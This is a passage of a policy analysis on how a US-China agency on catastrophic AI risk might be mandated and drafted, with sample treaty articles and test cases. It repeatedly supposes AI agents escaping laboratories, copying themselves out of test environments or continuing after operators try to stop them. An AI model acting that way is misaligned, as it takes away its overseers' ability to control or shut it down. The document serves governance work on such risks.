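| US request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A delay of about twelve days | Getting early access to hacking tools |
| Chinese filing and content tests | Retraining and delay | Political control |
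| Chinese incident reporting | Some administrative work | Political control |
| Chinese draft export controls on AI, October 2026 | Possible loss of foreign users | Keeping useful technology from rivals |

The September accord is the least demanding of the American restraints. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

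The June order was much more disruptive, since Anthropic had to switch off two of its best models worldwide. But the order applied only to foreign nationals, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the Commerce Department cited "undefined national security concerns". A government that wanted only to keep a weapon from its rivals might have done the same. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of fear, because it kept the model from most American customers too, under a president who wants to win the race. However, the limits lasted less than two weeks, and the government was concerned about hacking, not engineered viruses or loss of control.

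China's restraints have mostly been about other dangers. The filing system shows that Beijing will delay a product and make a company retrain it, but political control is enough to explain that. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting. Such reporting could help with a dangerous accident, but it also helps regulators keep control. The draft export controls look more promising, since they cover AI for generating malware and could lead Chinese companies to lose foreign users. But they aren't final, and they could also serve to keep valuable technology in China.

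By this test, the United States has given somewhat better evidence that it fears AI hacking. Neither national government has yet imposed a restraint that would be hard to explain without a fear of engineered viruses or loss of control. Biden's short-lived reporting requirement covered both dangers but didn't make anyone hold back a model.

Companies can also support their safety claims by accepting disadvantages. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which exposes its secrets and mistakes. It also wants governments to require the same of its competitors, which would remove much of the disadvantage. Global Times roughly judges companies by this standard when it points out that those calling for a slowdown are still adding computing power and preparing new models.

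RAND describes a Cold War precedent for a more convincing signal. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Making a rival's arsenal safer is hard to explain unless Washington feared an accidental or rogue launch. American officials did not want to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that safer weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. The same objection could apply to helping China make its AI more reliable.

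American officials could do the equivalent today by telling Beijing about a dangerous flaw that an AI model had found in Chinese power grid software, instead of keeping it for an attack. China could report, before any foreigner noticed, that a Chinese model had escaped from a laboratory. Either government could withhold its country's best model from everyone, including its own armed forces, because the model gave too much help with a virus.

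Restraint by one government would ease the other's suspicion only if the other could see it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only successful filings, and the White House keeps most of its testing framework secret, so either government might already have stopped a dangerous model without the other knowing. To show that it had, it would have to announce which model it stopped and why, which would embarrass one of its own companies in front of a rival.

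## Would a joint mandate shrink to the least ambitious position?

If both governments had to approve everything a joint agency did, the agency could go only as far as the more reluctant government allowed. The political scientist Arild Underdal made the best-known version of this argument in a 1980 book about managing fisheries in the north-east Atlantic.

### Underdal's law

Suppose two countries fish the same stock of cod. One would cut its catch by 40 percent if the other did the same, but the other would cut by at most 10 percent. They will probably agree on 10 percent. Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". It applies when all the significant parties must agree and they judge the proposal "only on its own merits". He concluded that joint action will then be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The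 Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006).

The need for agreement gives every party a veto. If each proposal is judged on its own merits, a reluctant country can't be won over with side payments, such as money or a concession on another subject. Underdal knew that governments sometimes make side payments, and that arguments or political pressure can also change a government's position. He still thought that the system favoured whoever opposed new joint action. In 1998 he revised his account so that only parties an agreement can't do without have a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect without the United States, but a US-China agency could not exist without both countries.

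Underdal also assumed that each government cares only about its own gains, which is doubtful here. If a shared test made both countries safer but taught Chinese developers more than American ones, Washington might still refuse it. The result could then be even less ambitious than the law predicts.

The law also seems to need a single scale of ambition, because otherwise nobody could tell which programme was the least ambitious. Underdal did not state this, but Hovi and Sprinz read the law that way. They call one programme more ambitious than another if it involves more countries, more issues, stricter rules or more international authority. They admit that two programmes may be impossible to rank if one covers more issues and the other has stricter rules. In an AI agency's mandate, these would be differences in scope and depth.

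### Three risks instead of one scale

In this invented example, 0 means that the agency does nothing about a risk, 1 that officials talk about it, 2 that governments report incidents to each other, 3 that they run shared tests, and 4 that inspectors visit companies. Each number in the table is the highest level a government would accept for that risk if the deal covered nothing else.

| Risk | United States | China | Lower of the two |
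|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Political content | 0 | 4 | 0 |

China is less willing to work on biological misuse, and the United States is less willing to work on the other two risks, so neither is more reluctant overall. If they considered each risk separately, they could agree on a narrow mandate to report incidents involving engineered viruses and escaped AI agents, leaving out political content.

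A joint mandate would be empty if the agency had to treat every risk the same way. The United States would accept no duties on content, so there would be none on the other two kinds of risk either, and neither government would have to warn the other about a virus. A negotiator who insists on a "comprehensive" agency with uniform duties could therefore end up with no agency.

The scores probably overstate what both governments would accept. The September warning line comes closest to a 2, but they have not published a definition of an incident. China's 4 on content is the least realistic score, because Beijing might want inspectors to check foreign chatbots but would be very unlikely to invite them to check Chinese ones. Lowering it to a 1 would not change the result, because the United States would still accept nothing on content.

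A mandate can be narrow without being weak. Talks about all three risks would score 1, 1 and 1. They would cover more subjects than an arrangement scoring 2, 2 and 0, but would not oblige anyone to report an escaped agent. The existing dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" is close to this weaker arrangement. Governments often accept such arrangements more easily because they can agree to them without settling their purpose. Trump's "minimum guardrails", which he and Xi did not define, may be another example.

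The table also assumes that the governments agree on which row a case belongs in. Their different ideas of safety can lead them to disagree, which is a problem Underdal's law does not cover. Suppose thousands of AI agents keep posting about Chinese politics after their American operator has lost track of them. China might report this as a loss of control, where both governments accept a 2. American officials might see it as a request to help remove political speech, for which they accept nothing. If the case were treated as a loss of control, the United States would have agreed to more than it intended, even though the minimum for each row had not changed.

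Guo and Zhang's claim that the two countries' policies are incommensurable applies better to this kind of case than to AI policy as a whole. Each government can rank its own preferences about engineered viruses, but has trouble when one event fits two categories. A clear definition of an escaped agent would therefore help more than general agreement on what safety means.

### Trading one risk for another

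Once governments trade concessions, a mandate can grow instead of shrinking. The next table shows, again with invented numbers, how much each government would gain or lose from going one level beyond the mandate of 2, 2 and 0.

| Change | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, from reports to shared tests | +3 | −1 |
| Loss of control, from reports to shared tests | −1 | +2 |
| Political content, from nothing to talks | −2 | +3 |

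One government or the other would reject each change if it were proposed alone. But if they agreed to shared tests for biological misuse and talks about content as a package, the United States would gain 1 and China would gain 2. The mandate would become 3, 2 and 1. It would go deeper on the risk that worries Washington most, but it would also include political content, which the item-by-item bargain left out.

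Even if talks about content seem a small concession in exchange for testing whether models can help someone build a virus, the next negotiation could require a larger one. At level 2, American officials would have to tell Beijing when an American chatbot was spreading material that China bans. A company might then make its chatbot more cautious about China for users everywhere to avoid appearing in those reports.

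The two governments could also make a trade that leaves out content, as long as each wants something on the catastrophic risks. The United States could accept shared tests for loss of control if China accepted them for biological misuse. In this example, the United States would gain 2 and China would gain 1, and the mandate would be 3 for each of those risks and 0 for content. But China would prefer the deal that includes content and might hold out for it.

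The most obvious concession Washington could offer from outside AI safety is to ease chip controls. Keeping chips out of the talks, as Washington did in its proposal for a warning line, protects the talks from the trade dispute but removes the concession most likely to persuade Beijing to accept a deeper agreement. China would then have more reason to ask for a concession on content.

### When the law does not hold

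Hovi and Sprinz describe several situations in which the least ambitious programme need not prevail. The simplest is majority voting. In a database of environmental agreements, 47 percent of the formal decision rules called for unanimity or consensus, though in practice governments used one or the other in 79 percent of cases. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization can also be outvoted. Majority voting would not help an agency with only two members, since a majority would need both. If other countries joined, Washington and Beijing would probably each demand a veto.

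The law also assumes that governments go their separate ways if they fail to agree, but often they fall back on an existing arrangement, which the veto then protects. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could block their removal. In 1996 and 1997, Britain wanted to limit European Union governments' liability for breaking EU law. It needed every other member's consent and didn't get it, so the more ambitious existing rules survived.

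As long as changes to a joint agency's mandate needed both members' consent, either government could block them. The United States could keep content out if the founders had excluded it, and China could keep it in if they had included it as part of a trade. Neither government could remove the duty to report a dangerous model on its own.

One objection to Hovi and Sprinz's argument is that a government can leave. They accept that the argument works best when leaving is impractical, and that an environmental treaty may be easier to leave than the EU. A two-member agency would be easier still to leave, and it would end when either member left. An American president who disliked a testing rule could end it without China's consent by leaving the agency, but would lose the warning line too.

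The order of votes can also matter. Suppose the two governments vote once on each of the trades described above, both of which they prefer to no trade. If they vote first on the trade that includes content, the United States can reject it, because China will then accept the one limited to catastrophic risks. If they vote on the narrower trade first, China can reject it and get the one with content. Hovi and Sprinz use a similar example to show that even the most ambitious proposal can win under unanimity. But real negotiators can bring back a rejected proposal. Between two governments, patience and the ability to live without a deal probably matter more than the order of votes.

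### Would it help to start small?

Another response to the law is to begin with a few committed members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that large international bodies tend to become deeper if they start small than if they start with many members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven countries ranked from least to most polluting. If all eleven join and vote on one pollution limit, they adopt the limit preferred by the sixth country, which is in the middle. If only the five cleanest join, they adopt the third country's preferred limit, which is much stricter. The group can admit the others later, as they become willing to accept strict limits.

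Gilligan objects that this holds only if every member must follow the same policy. Many agreements let members adopt different policies. The Kyoto Protocol set different emission targets for different countries, so one country's reluctance did not have to weaken the others' targets. In his model, the conflict between having many members and deep commitments disappears once countries can accept different obligations.

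An AI agency could use this idea too. American companies might submit their models to shared tests for biological risks while Chinese companies only reported incidents, and the roles could be reversed for loss-of-control risks. But US senators would probably dislike an agreement that opened American laboratories further than Chinese ones for one risk, even if it did the opposite for another. In 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries, which included China.

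Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that having many members limits the depth of an initial trade agreement, because larger groups have more varied preferences. They do not expect this problem in follow-up agreements. If AI agreements worked the same way, a modest first agreement would not necessarily keep later ones modest. But the comparison may well not hold, because trade partners do not usually suspect each other of preparing for war.

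All this research is about the number of countries, so it does not directly show that an agency with few subjects will deepen its work on them. It also gives less support to a US-China agency than the agency's small membership suggests. In the model, starting small works because the first members are the keenest, whereas the United States and China would found an agency because they are the most important countries in AI, even though they agree on little. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, did recommend limiting climate agreements to the countries that matter most. Limiting an AI agreement in the same way would remove dozens of possible vetoes, but it would still have to satisfy the United States and China, which are the hardest countries to satisfy.

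### Information security or cybersecurity

Governments at the United Nations have argued for almost thirty years about whether agreements on computers should also cover political content. Western governments usually speak of cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which to them also includes protecting the state and society from harmful information. Engineers often use the two terms almost interchangeably, so a reader could easily miss the difference.

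Russia first proposed an international treaty on information security in 1998 and submitted a text with China in 2011, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Western countries refused. UN expert groups, a compromise between Washington and Moscow, produced voluntary norms instead, including a 2015 norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, now continues this work. At its first full session in July 2026, governments discussed threats, voluntary norms and a directory of contacts, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. That is somewhere between 1 and 2 on the invented scale, so the sceptics' prediction looks about right in this case.

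Talks on crime went further. The main existing treaty was the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which now has 82 members, including the United States. Russia and China never signed it. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes how Moscow's name for a replacement changed. Russia presented a draft on "cybercrime" in 2016, and by 2017 it had become a draft on "information crime". In 2019 a divided General Assembly voted to start negotiations on the use of information technology "for criminal purposes", which could mean almost any crime.

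The United States and the EU had opposed the talks but took part in them. *Back to the territorial state* (Sukumar and Basu, 2024) compares Russian and Chinese proposals with successive drafts. China wanted to make the "dissemination of false information" a crime. At the time, The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’* described this proposal as likely to meet Western opposition. Russia wanted a longer list of crimes. The table compares these proposals with the text governments adopted in 2024 and with what Russia and China have asked for since.

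| Subject | In the 2024 convention? | In later proposals for a protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and online fraud | Yes | Already covered |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Already covered |
| A special crime for attacks on critical computer systems | No, though general hacking offences apply | Yes, from Russia |
| Extremism | No | Yes, from Russia |
| Spreading false information | No | Yes, from China, when people use AI to do it |

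The negotiators also covered intimate images shared without consent, but they left out content that some governments ban and others protect. This is close to the item-by-item result in the invented example. It suggests that a joint AI agency might easily take on sexual deepfakes, which few governments would defend, even though deepfakes have little to do with catastrophic risk.

China accepted much less than it had asked for. By September 2023 it had stopped pursuing several of the crimes it had proposed, while Russia kept pressing for more. Sukumar and Basu think that China preferred some treaty to none because it has much more to lose than Russia if the online economy suffers. This is the best evidence here for a narrow AI mandate, because it shows that Beijing can want rules on political content and still sign an agreement without them.

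### How content can come back

The convention's list of crimes is fairly short, but its rules on sharing electronic evidence apply to any "serious crime", one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that jails people for five years for an "extremist" post could ask another country for the author's messages. The other country could refuse if the post was not a crime under its own law, or if the request looked like political persecution. Russia, without China's support, tried and failed to remove the safeguard against persecution.

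An AI agency could have the same weakness if its founders limited its tests to viruses and escaped agents but let either government request information about any "serious AI incident". That phrase could also cover a chatbot's political answers.

Content also returned through a promise of further talks. The General Assembly resolution that adopted the convention told the negotiating committee to draft a supplementary protocol, which could add more crimes. Digital Watch reported that some delegates had complained during the negotiations that this plan settled the outcome in advance. The protocol looks like a concession made in exchange for leaving those crimes out of the main text, though no government has described it as one.

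*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes what governments now want from the protocol. In August 2026, less than two years after the General Assembly adopted the convention, China proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. It also proposed that payment and advertising companies could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, crimes involving "historical content" and the criminal use of AI, and includes a catch-all clause for other deliberate online acts that cause substantial harm.

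Anjum and Abdalla doubt that AI needs new crimes, since the convention already applies whatever technology a criminal uses, including an AI agent used to break into a bank. Britain wants governments to show that no existing agreement, including the convention, covers a problem before they add a new crime. Brazil supports the protocol but warns against including crimes without enough international agreement, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The United States considers the protocol premature. The committee is due to meet in January 2027.

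China's proposal may fail, and a protocol would bind only the countries that joined it. But the founders of an AI agency should expect the same request if they leave content for later. Postponing a difficult subject can be a sensible way to finish a first agreement. Drafters can use legal devices to make the subject harder to add later, but a promise to negotiate about it makes adding it easier.

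### Who signed, and who did not

The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. The United Nations counted 71 countries and the EU as signatories at the signing ceremony in Hanoi the following October. China, Russia and Britain signed, but the United States declined, as The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reports. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories by December 2026, including Canada and Australia. Only three countries had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

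So leaving out the most disputed content was enough to get China, Russia and many Western countries to sign the same text, but not the United States. A mandate that excludes content might still fail in Washington for other reasons, such as dislike of the UN. Meduza reports that the Russian government plans to ratify with reservations, which are formal statements that a country does not accept particular provisions.

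### Where the comparison with AI fails

The cybercrime talks don't test Underdal's law as directly as a US-China agency would, because governments in the talks could outvote each other. A majority started the negotiations over American and European opposition. At the final session, Iran forced votes on removing human rights clauses and lost. In a two-member agency, American diplomats could not rely on a hundred other countries to defeat a Chinese proposal, but they could block it themselves.

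The United States also had a good alternative to the cybercrime convention, because it could go on exchanging evidence with its partners in the Budapest Convention whether or not China joined. For AI, an agreement among allies would be a poor substitute for warnings from Beijing. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the British government might not know about it and so could not warn Washington. The United States therefore has more to lose if talks with China on AI fail, which makes a narrow agreement somewhat more likely than the cybercrime case suggests.

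China may need a foreign company's help to identify someone who posts banned material on social media, but it can block a foreign chatbot by itself. Content should therefore be easier to leave out of an AI agreement than out of a cybercrime treaty, except where AI agents run campaigns from abroad.

The United States and China would find it harder to agree on demanding commitments than governments did in the cybercrime talks. Those governments were mostly promising to pursue hackers and fraudsters they already considered criminals, and they had the Budapest Convention as a model for defining the offences. A joint AI agency would test the products of companies that their own governments want to succeed. Neither national government has a binding domestic rule on how much help with a virus an AI model may give, so negotiators would have no law to copy.

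They would also have less time. The UN took five years to agree on the cybercrime convention after voting to start talks, and the convention was still not in force two years later. Hacking changed little as a crime over those seven years, while AI went from models that struggled to write a coherent page to agents that broke into other companies' computers.

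## Drafting a mandate limited to catastrophic risk

To confine a joint agency to catastrophic risk, negotiators would have to define the term. California and New York have defined it in law, and the EU has a looser definition in a code of practice for AI companies.

### Three existing definitions

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by both scale and cause. The definition covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person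 did it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and causes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) attributes this to a compromise that borrowed much of California's wording, after the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. Neither law counts a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage, so an escaped agent that only reduced its developer's market value by a billion dollars would not have caused a catastrophe under either.

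The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter defines the risks it covers without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Companies that sign must assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples of these range from major accidents to "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

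| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | No figure |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| Causes | Closed list of three | The same three | Four named, others possible |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a single death qualifies as a serious incident, and so does a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* still lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

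### A number, a list or a test

A harm threshold alone would be a poor basis for a US-China agency. The figures are somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, so it would not have covered a disaster that killed 70, although the final law would. A bigger problem is that a threshold does not limit what causes the harm. Suppose a chatbot's accurate account of a police killing set off riots in which 60 people died. Beijing could ask the agency to deal with the chatbot, and Washington would have no basis in the text for refusing.

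A list of causes would exclude that case only if the list were closed. A Chinese negotiator who wanted "false content" in the mandate could point out that the EU's code already mentions it.

A capability test can measure what a model is able to do before the model hurts anyone, so it suits checks before release. It works less well for loss of control, because a model with modest abilities can still escape. The test also needs a limit on what a model may be able to do, and neither the US nor the Chinese national government has published one for help with weapons.

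A workable draft could define the agency's scope with a closed list of risks and use capability tests to decide which models need attention. It could keep a numerical harm threshold only for cyberattacks, since small ones are common.

> Article 1. The agency deals only with the danger that general-purpose computer models, or agents built on them, will (a) give expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) carry out, or give expert-level help with, a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage; or (c) act outside their operator's control, by continuing after the operator tries to stop them, or by copying themselves or entering other people's computers without permission. Information that people can already find elsewhere does not count as expert-level help.

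California's law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that closely directed a model's hacking might fall outside it. Article 1(b) covers such attacks. The article's last sentence, adapted from a Californian exception, would stop a tester from failing a model for repeating a textbook paragraph about a toxin. The article also avoids both governments' names for the technology and the words "safety" and "security", so translators would not have to argue about anquan, which can mean either.

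The draft does not set a threshold of computing power for the models it covers. That figure should go in a technical annex because it will quickly become outdated. Both state laws use 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> poses systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years.

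### Which incidents to report

When the United States and China agreed on a warning line in September 2026, they left the definition of a "major risk" until later. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, argued that if the two countries can't agree on that definition, they have no basis for coordinating anything else, so it put definitions ahead of reporting rules in its agenda for November. Its examples of reportable incidents were models that get out of control or escape.

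The American proposal instead covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). An agent that escaped from a laboratory and did nothing harmful would meet the Chinese description but perhaps not the American one. The reverse would be true if spies stole a model that was very good at hacking.

The American wording would also make it harder to keep political speech out of the agreement. In Chinese policy, national security includes the security of the political system, so a Chinese official could report a chatbot as a national security threat for questioning one-party rule. American negotiators who want to exclude political speech would do better to accept "escape" and "loss of control" as the starting point.

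In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) argue that a threshold for involving other countries works only if everyone knows what counts as an incident and who has the data to detect one. They also want the definition to cover patterns of incidents. Ten cases in a month of an agent copying itself to a single server might justify alerting a minister, even if one case may not.

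> Article 2. Each government warns the other within 48 hours after a developer on its territory discovers that:
>
> (a) someone has used a model to attempt an attack described in Article 1;
>
> (b) a model or agent has acted outside control as described in Article 1; or
>
> (c) someone has stolen a model capable of such an attack.
>
> The duty applies even if nobody came to harm, but only if the danger could cross a border. The governments exchange a list of lesser cases every month and keep all reports confidential.

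The 48 hours come from *Incident reporting*, a set of sample terms for a US-China arrangement. Those terms would also make an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure reportable. *Incident reporting* predicts that, because of mistrust, reporting will be most feasible if it is voluntary, confidential and free of punishment. Article 2 keeps reports confidential and sets no penalty, because a government that expected punishment would have a reason to hide an accident. But it requires reporting, because a government embarrassed by an accident could otherwise say nothing without breaking any promise.

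Article 2 counts the 48 hours from the developer's discovery of an incident, because the federal government might learn of it much later. Suppose a Californian company discovers on 1 March that its agent has escaped and injured someone. State law gives the company until 16 March to report this, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. State officials may then pass the report to Washington, but they do not have to. If the 48 hours began only when the federal government found out, Beijing might not hear until 18 March. The United States would therefore need a federal reporting law to comply with Article 2.

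Existing lines between the two governments would be too slow. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that the defence telephone link between the two capitals requires 48 hours' notice for a call. It adds that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan.

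### What the agency must leave alone

American drafters would probably want to exclude "lawful expression" from the mandate. In a treaty with China, that phrase would not protect the speech most likely to cause a dispute. Calls for Taiwanese independence are illegal in China, so Chinese officials could say that the exclusion did not cover them. The text should instead exclude subjects of speech, regardless of either country's laws about them.

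> Article 3. The agency does not test, record or judge what models write about politics, history, religion or public affairs, whether or not either country's law allows such writing. This exclusion does not cover technical instructions for anything described in Article 1.

Without the second sentence, someone could put instructions for a nerve agent inside a political manifesto and claim that the agency had no right to look.

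> Article 4. The agency does not test models that only armed forces or intelligence services use. It treats a commercial model the same way regardless of who buys it. Article 2 still applies if a military model escapes onto civilian computers.

California's definition leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government". A similar exception for both governments in a treaty would be far too broad, because each could exempt almost anything by making it legal at home. Article 4 excludes only specialised military models. That is still a large gap, as supporters of covering military AI argue, but neither army is likely to accept a narrower exclusion.

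### How agencies outgrow their texts

An agency with a narrow founding text can still end up doing much more than its founders intended. One reason is that international organisations have implied powers, which are powers they need to do their work but their founding treaties do not mention. After a UN mediator was murdered in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided in 1949 that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although its charter did not provide for this.

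Staff at a joint AI agency could expand its work in small, reasonable steps. They might study how an escaped agent persuaded people to help it, in order to understand why it escaped. They might then start recording what agents post on social media, and eventually have a large collection of political messages that one of the two governments would like to see.

The same court also set a limit on the powers of international organisations. In 1993 the World Health Organization's assembly asked it whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused to answer because, unlike states, which can act on any subject, an international organisation has only the powers that states give it for a particular purpose. The judges called this the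 "principle of speciality". The WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons on health and prepare to treat the injured, but whether the weapons were legal made no difference to that work, because the injuries would be the same.

The International Court of Justice decided this by eleven votes to three. The judges added that an organisation does not gain a power it lacks just because most of its members vote, by the correct procedure, to use it.

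A similar argument could keep content out of a joint agency's mandate. If nobody has been able to stop a swarm of agents, the agency can help shut it down without deciding whether its posts are legal, because legality does not affect how to stop the agents.

The comparison with the WHO has limits. The judges relied partly on the division of work within the UN, which leaves questions about weapons to the main organisation rather than its health agency. That argument would not apply to a US-China agency outside the UN. The two members would probably also have to enforce the mandate themselves, without a court, because only authorised UN bodies can ask the court for advisory opinions, and neither China nor the United States accepts its general jurisdiction over disputes.

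The two governments would also have to object when the agency worked outside its mandate, because their silence could later be taken as consent. The judges checked whether the WHO's past practice showed that its members had agreed to a wider reading of its constitution, and found that it did not. If Washington ignored the joint agency's work on content for ten years, Beijing could argue that both governments had accepted that work as part of the mandate.

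An agency can also expand through technical annexes. The 1944 treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lists subjects for its standards, ending with any other matters concerning the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation". ICAO's council later adopted an annex on aircraft noise and, in 1974, one on protecting aviation from hijackers and saboteurs. Both additions were sensible, but if an AI treaty let its technical committee deal with any other matter of safety, the word for safety in the Chinese text would probably be anquan, and the committee could then write standards for content.

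A new director can also change what an agency does. Under the World Bank's founding articles, its officials must stay out of members' politics and consider only economic matters, and for decades the bank avoided the subject of corruption as too political. James Wolfensohn, who became its president in 1995, declared the next year that corruption was an economic problem, and fighting it became a major part of the bank's work. He was probably right, but the director of an AI agency could similarly expand its work by declaring deepfakes a problem of human control.

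The United States, like China, would have reasons to widen the agency's work. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said in his November speech in New York that progress in AI would create a need to engage in "new areas of risk management", but he did not name those areas.

> **Article 5.** Only the two governments, by written agreement, can add a danger to Article 1. Technical annexes can change how the agency measures a listed danger, but neither annexes nor past practice can add one. **Article 6.** The governments review Article 1 every two years. The list stays in force unless both agree to change it. **Article 7.** The governments approve money for each listed task. The agency accepts no other income and returns what it does not spend.

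Under Article 5, the governments could still disagree about whether a particular project fell within the list. If either government could stop any project by calling it political, it could also stop a test that embarrassed one of its companies. A panel of one expert from each country and a third whom both had chosen in advance could settle such disputes quickly. Scheduled tests for the listed dangers would continue in the meantime.

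The two-year interval follows the one that the EU chapter's drafters recommended for their own text. California requires a yearly review of which models and developers count as frontier ones, but not of what counts as catastrophic. A treaty that expired unless both governments renewed it would be riskier than one with a review date, because China could make talks on content a condition of each renewal, and that kind of trade would widen the mandate.

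Under Article 7 the governments fund the agency, whereas in New York large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them. With the power to charge companies, a joint agency could collect money for work that neither government had approved. However, Congress could shut down a government-funded agency by failing to pass a budget. Funding it for two years at a time would reduce that danger.

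### Trying the draft on five cases

These are the results for the five cases on which the two governments' ideas of safety differ.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Covered | Article 1(a) |
| An agent copies itself out of a test environment | Covered, even if nobody gets hurt | Article 1(c) |
| A fake video sets off a bank run | Not covered, however large the loss | Not on the list |
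| A chatbot describes the Tiananmen killings | Not covered | Article 3 |
| AI agents run a mass persuasion campaign | Unclear | Articles 1(c) and 3 conflict |

The draft handles the first four cases as intended, although some finance ministries would regret that it excludes the bank run. The persuasion campaign exposes two mistakes in the draft.

Suppose American activists use 5,000 agents to open accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo under invented names and argue for elections. The activists can stop the agents at any time, but the platform forbids fake accounts, so the agents are using its computers "without permission". Under Articles 1(c) and 2, Beijing could demand a warning about this political campaign.

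If the activists ordered the agents to stop and the agents carried on, both governments would have reason to want the agents shut down. But American officials could refuse to discuss the case, because Article 3 forbids the agency from recording what models write about politics. The draft therefore covers a campaign that the activists control, which it should leave alone, and may block action once nobody controls the agents.

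Two changes would fix most of this:

Article 1(c) is revised to read: "The agents act outside their operator's control, by continuing after the operator tries to stop them, or by copying themselves or breaking into computers when the operator has not told them to. Posting on a service open to the public is not breaking in." The following is added at the end of Article 3: "A report about agents outside control can describe how they run and how to stop them, but not their message. Neither government can use the report to ask for the removal of anything the agents have posted."

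The mandate would now exclude the activists' original campaign but cover the runaway agents. An operator could still pretend to have lost control of them to avoid blame. In that case, the company renting out the computers could often switch the agents off, and the agency would have no further reason to be involved.

Campaigns that somebody controls would remain outside the mandate, however large. This is a real loss, because the EU's code, Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and DeepSeek's release policy all treat manipulation as a serious danger. But the agency could hardly decide which campaigns were harmful without judging their messages, and the two governments would not agree on how to judge them.

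### Objections

Other countries might see little reason to join. Most governments have no frontier developer to test, and many want help getting AI more than they want protection from it. If the agency only tested whether models could help people make dangerous viruses and warned when models escaped human control, it could appear to serve only the United States and China.

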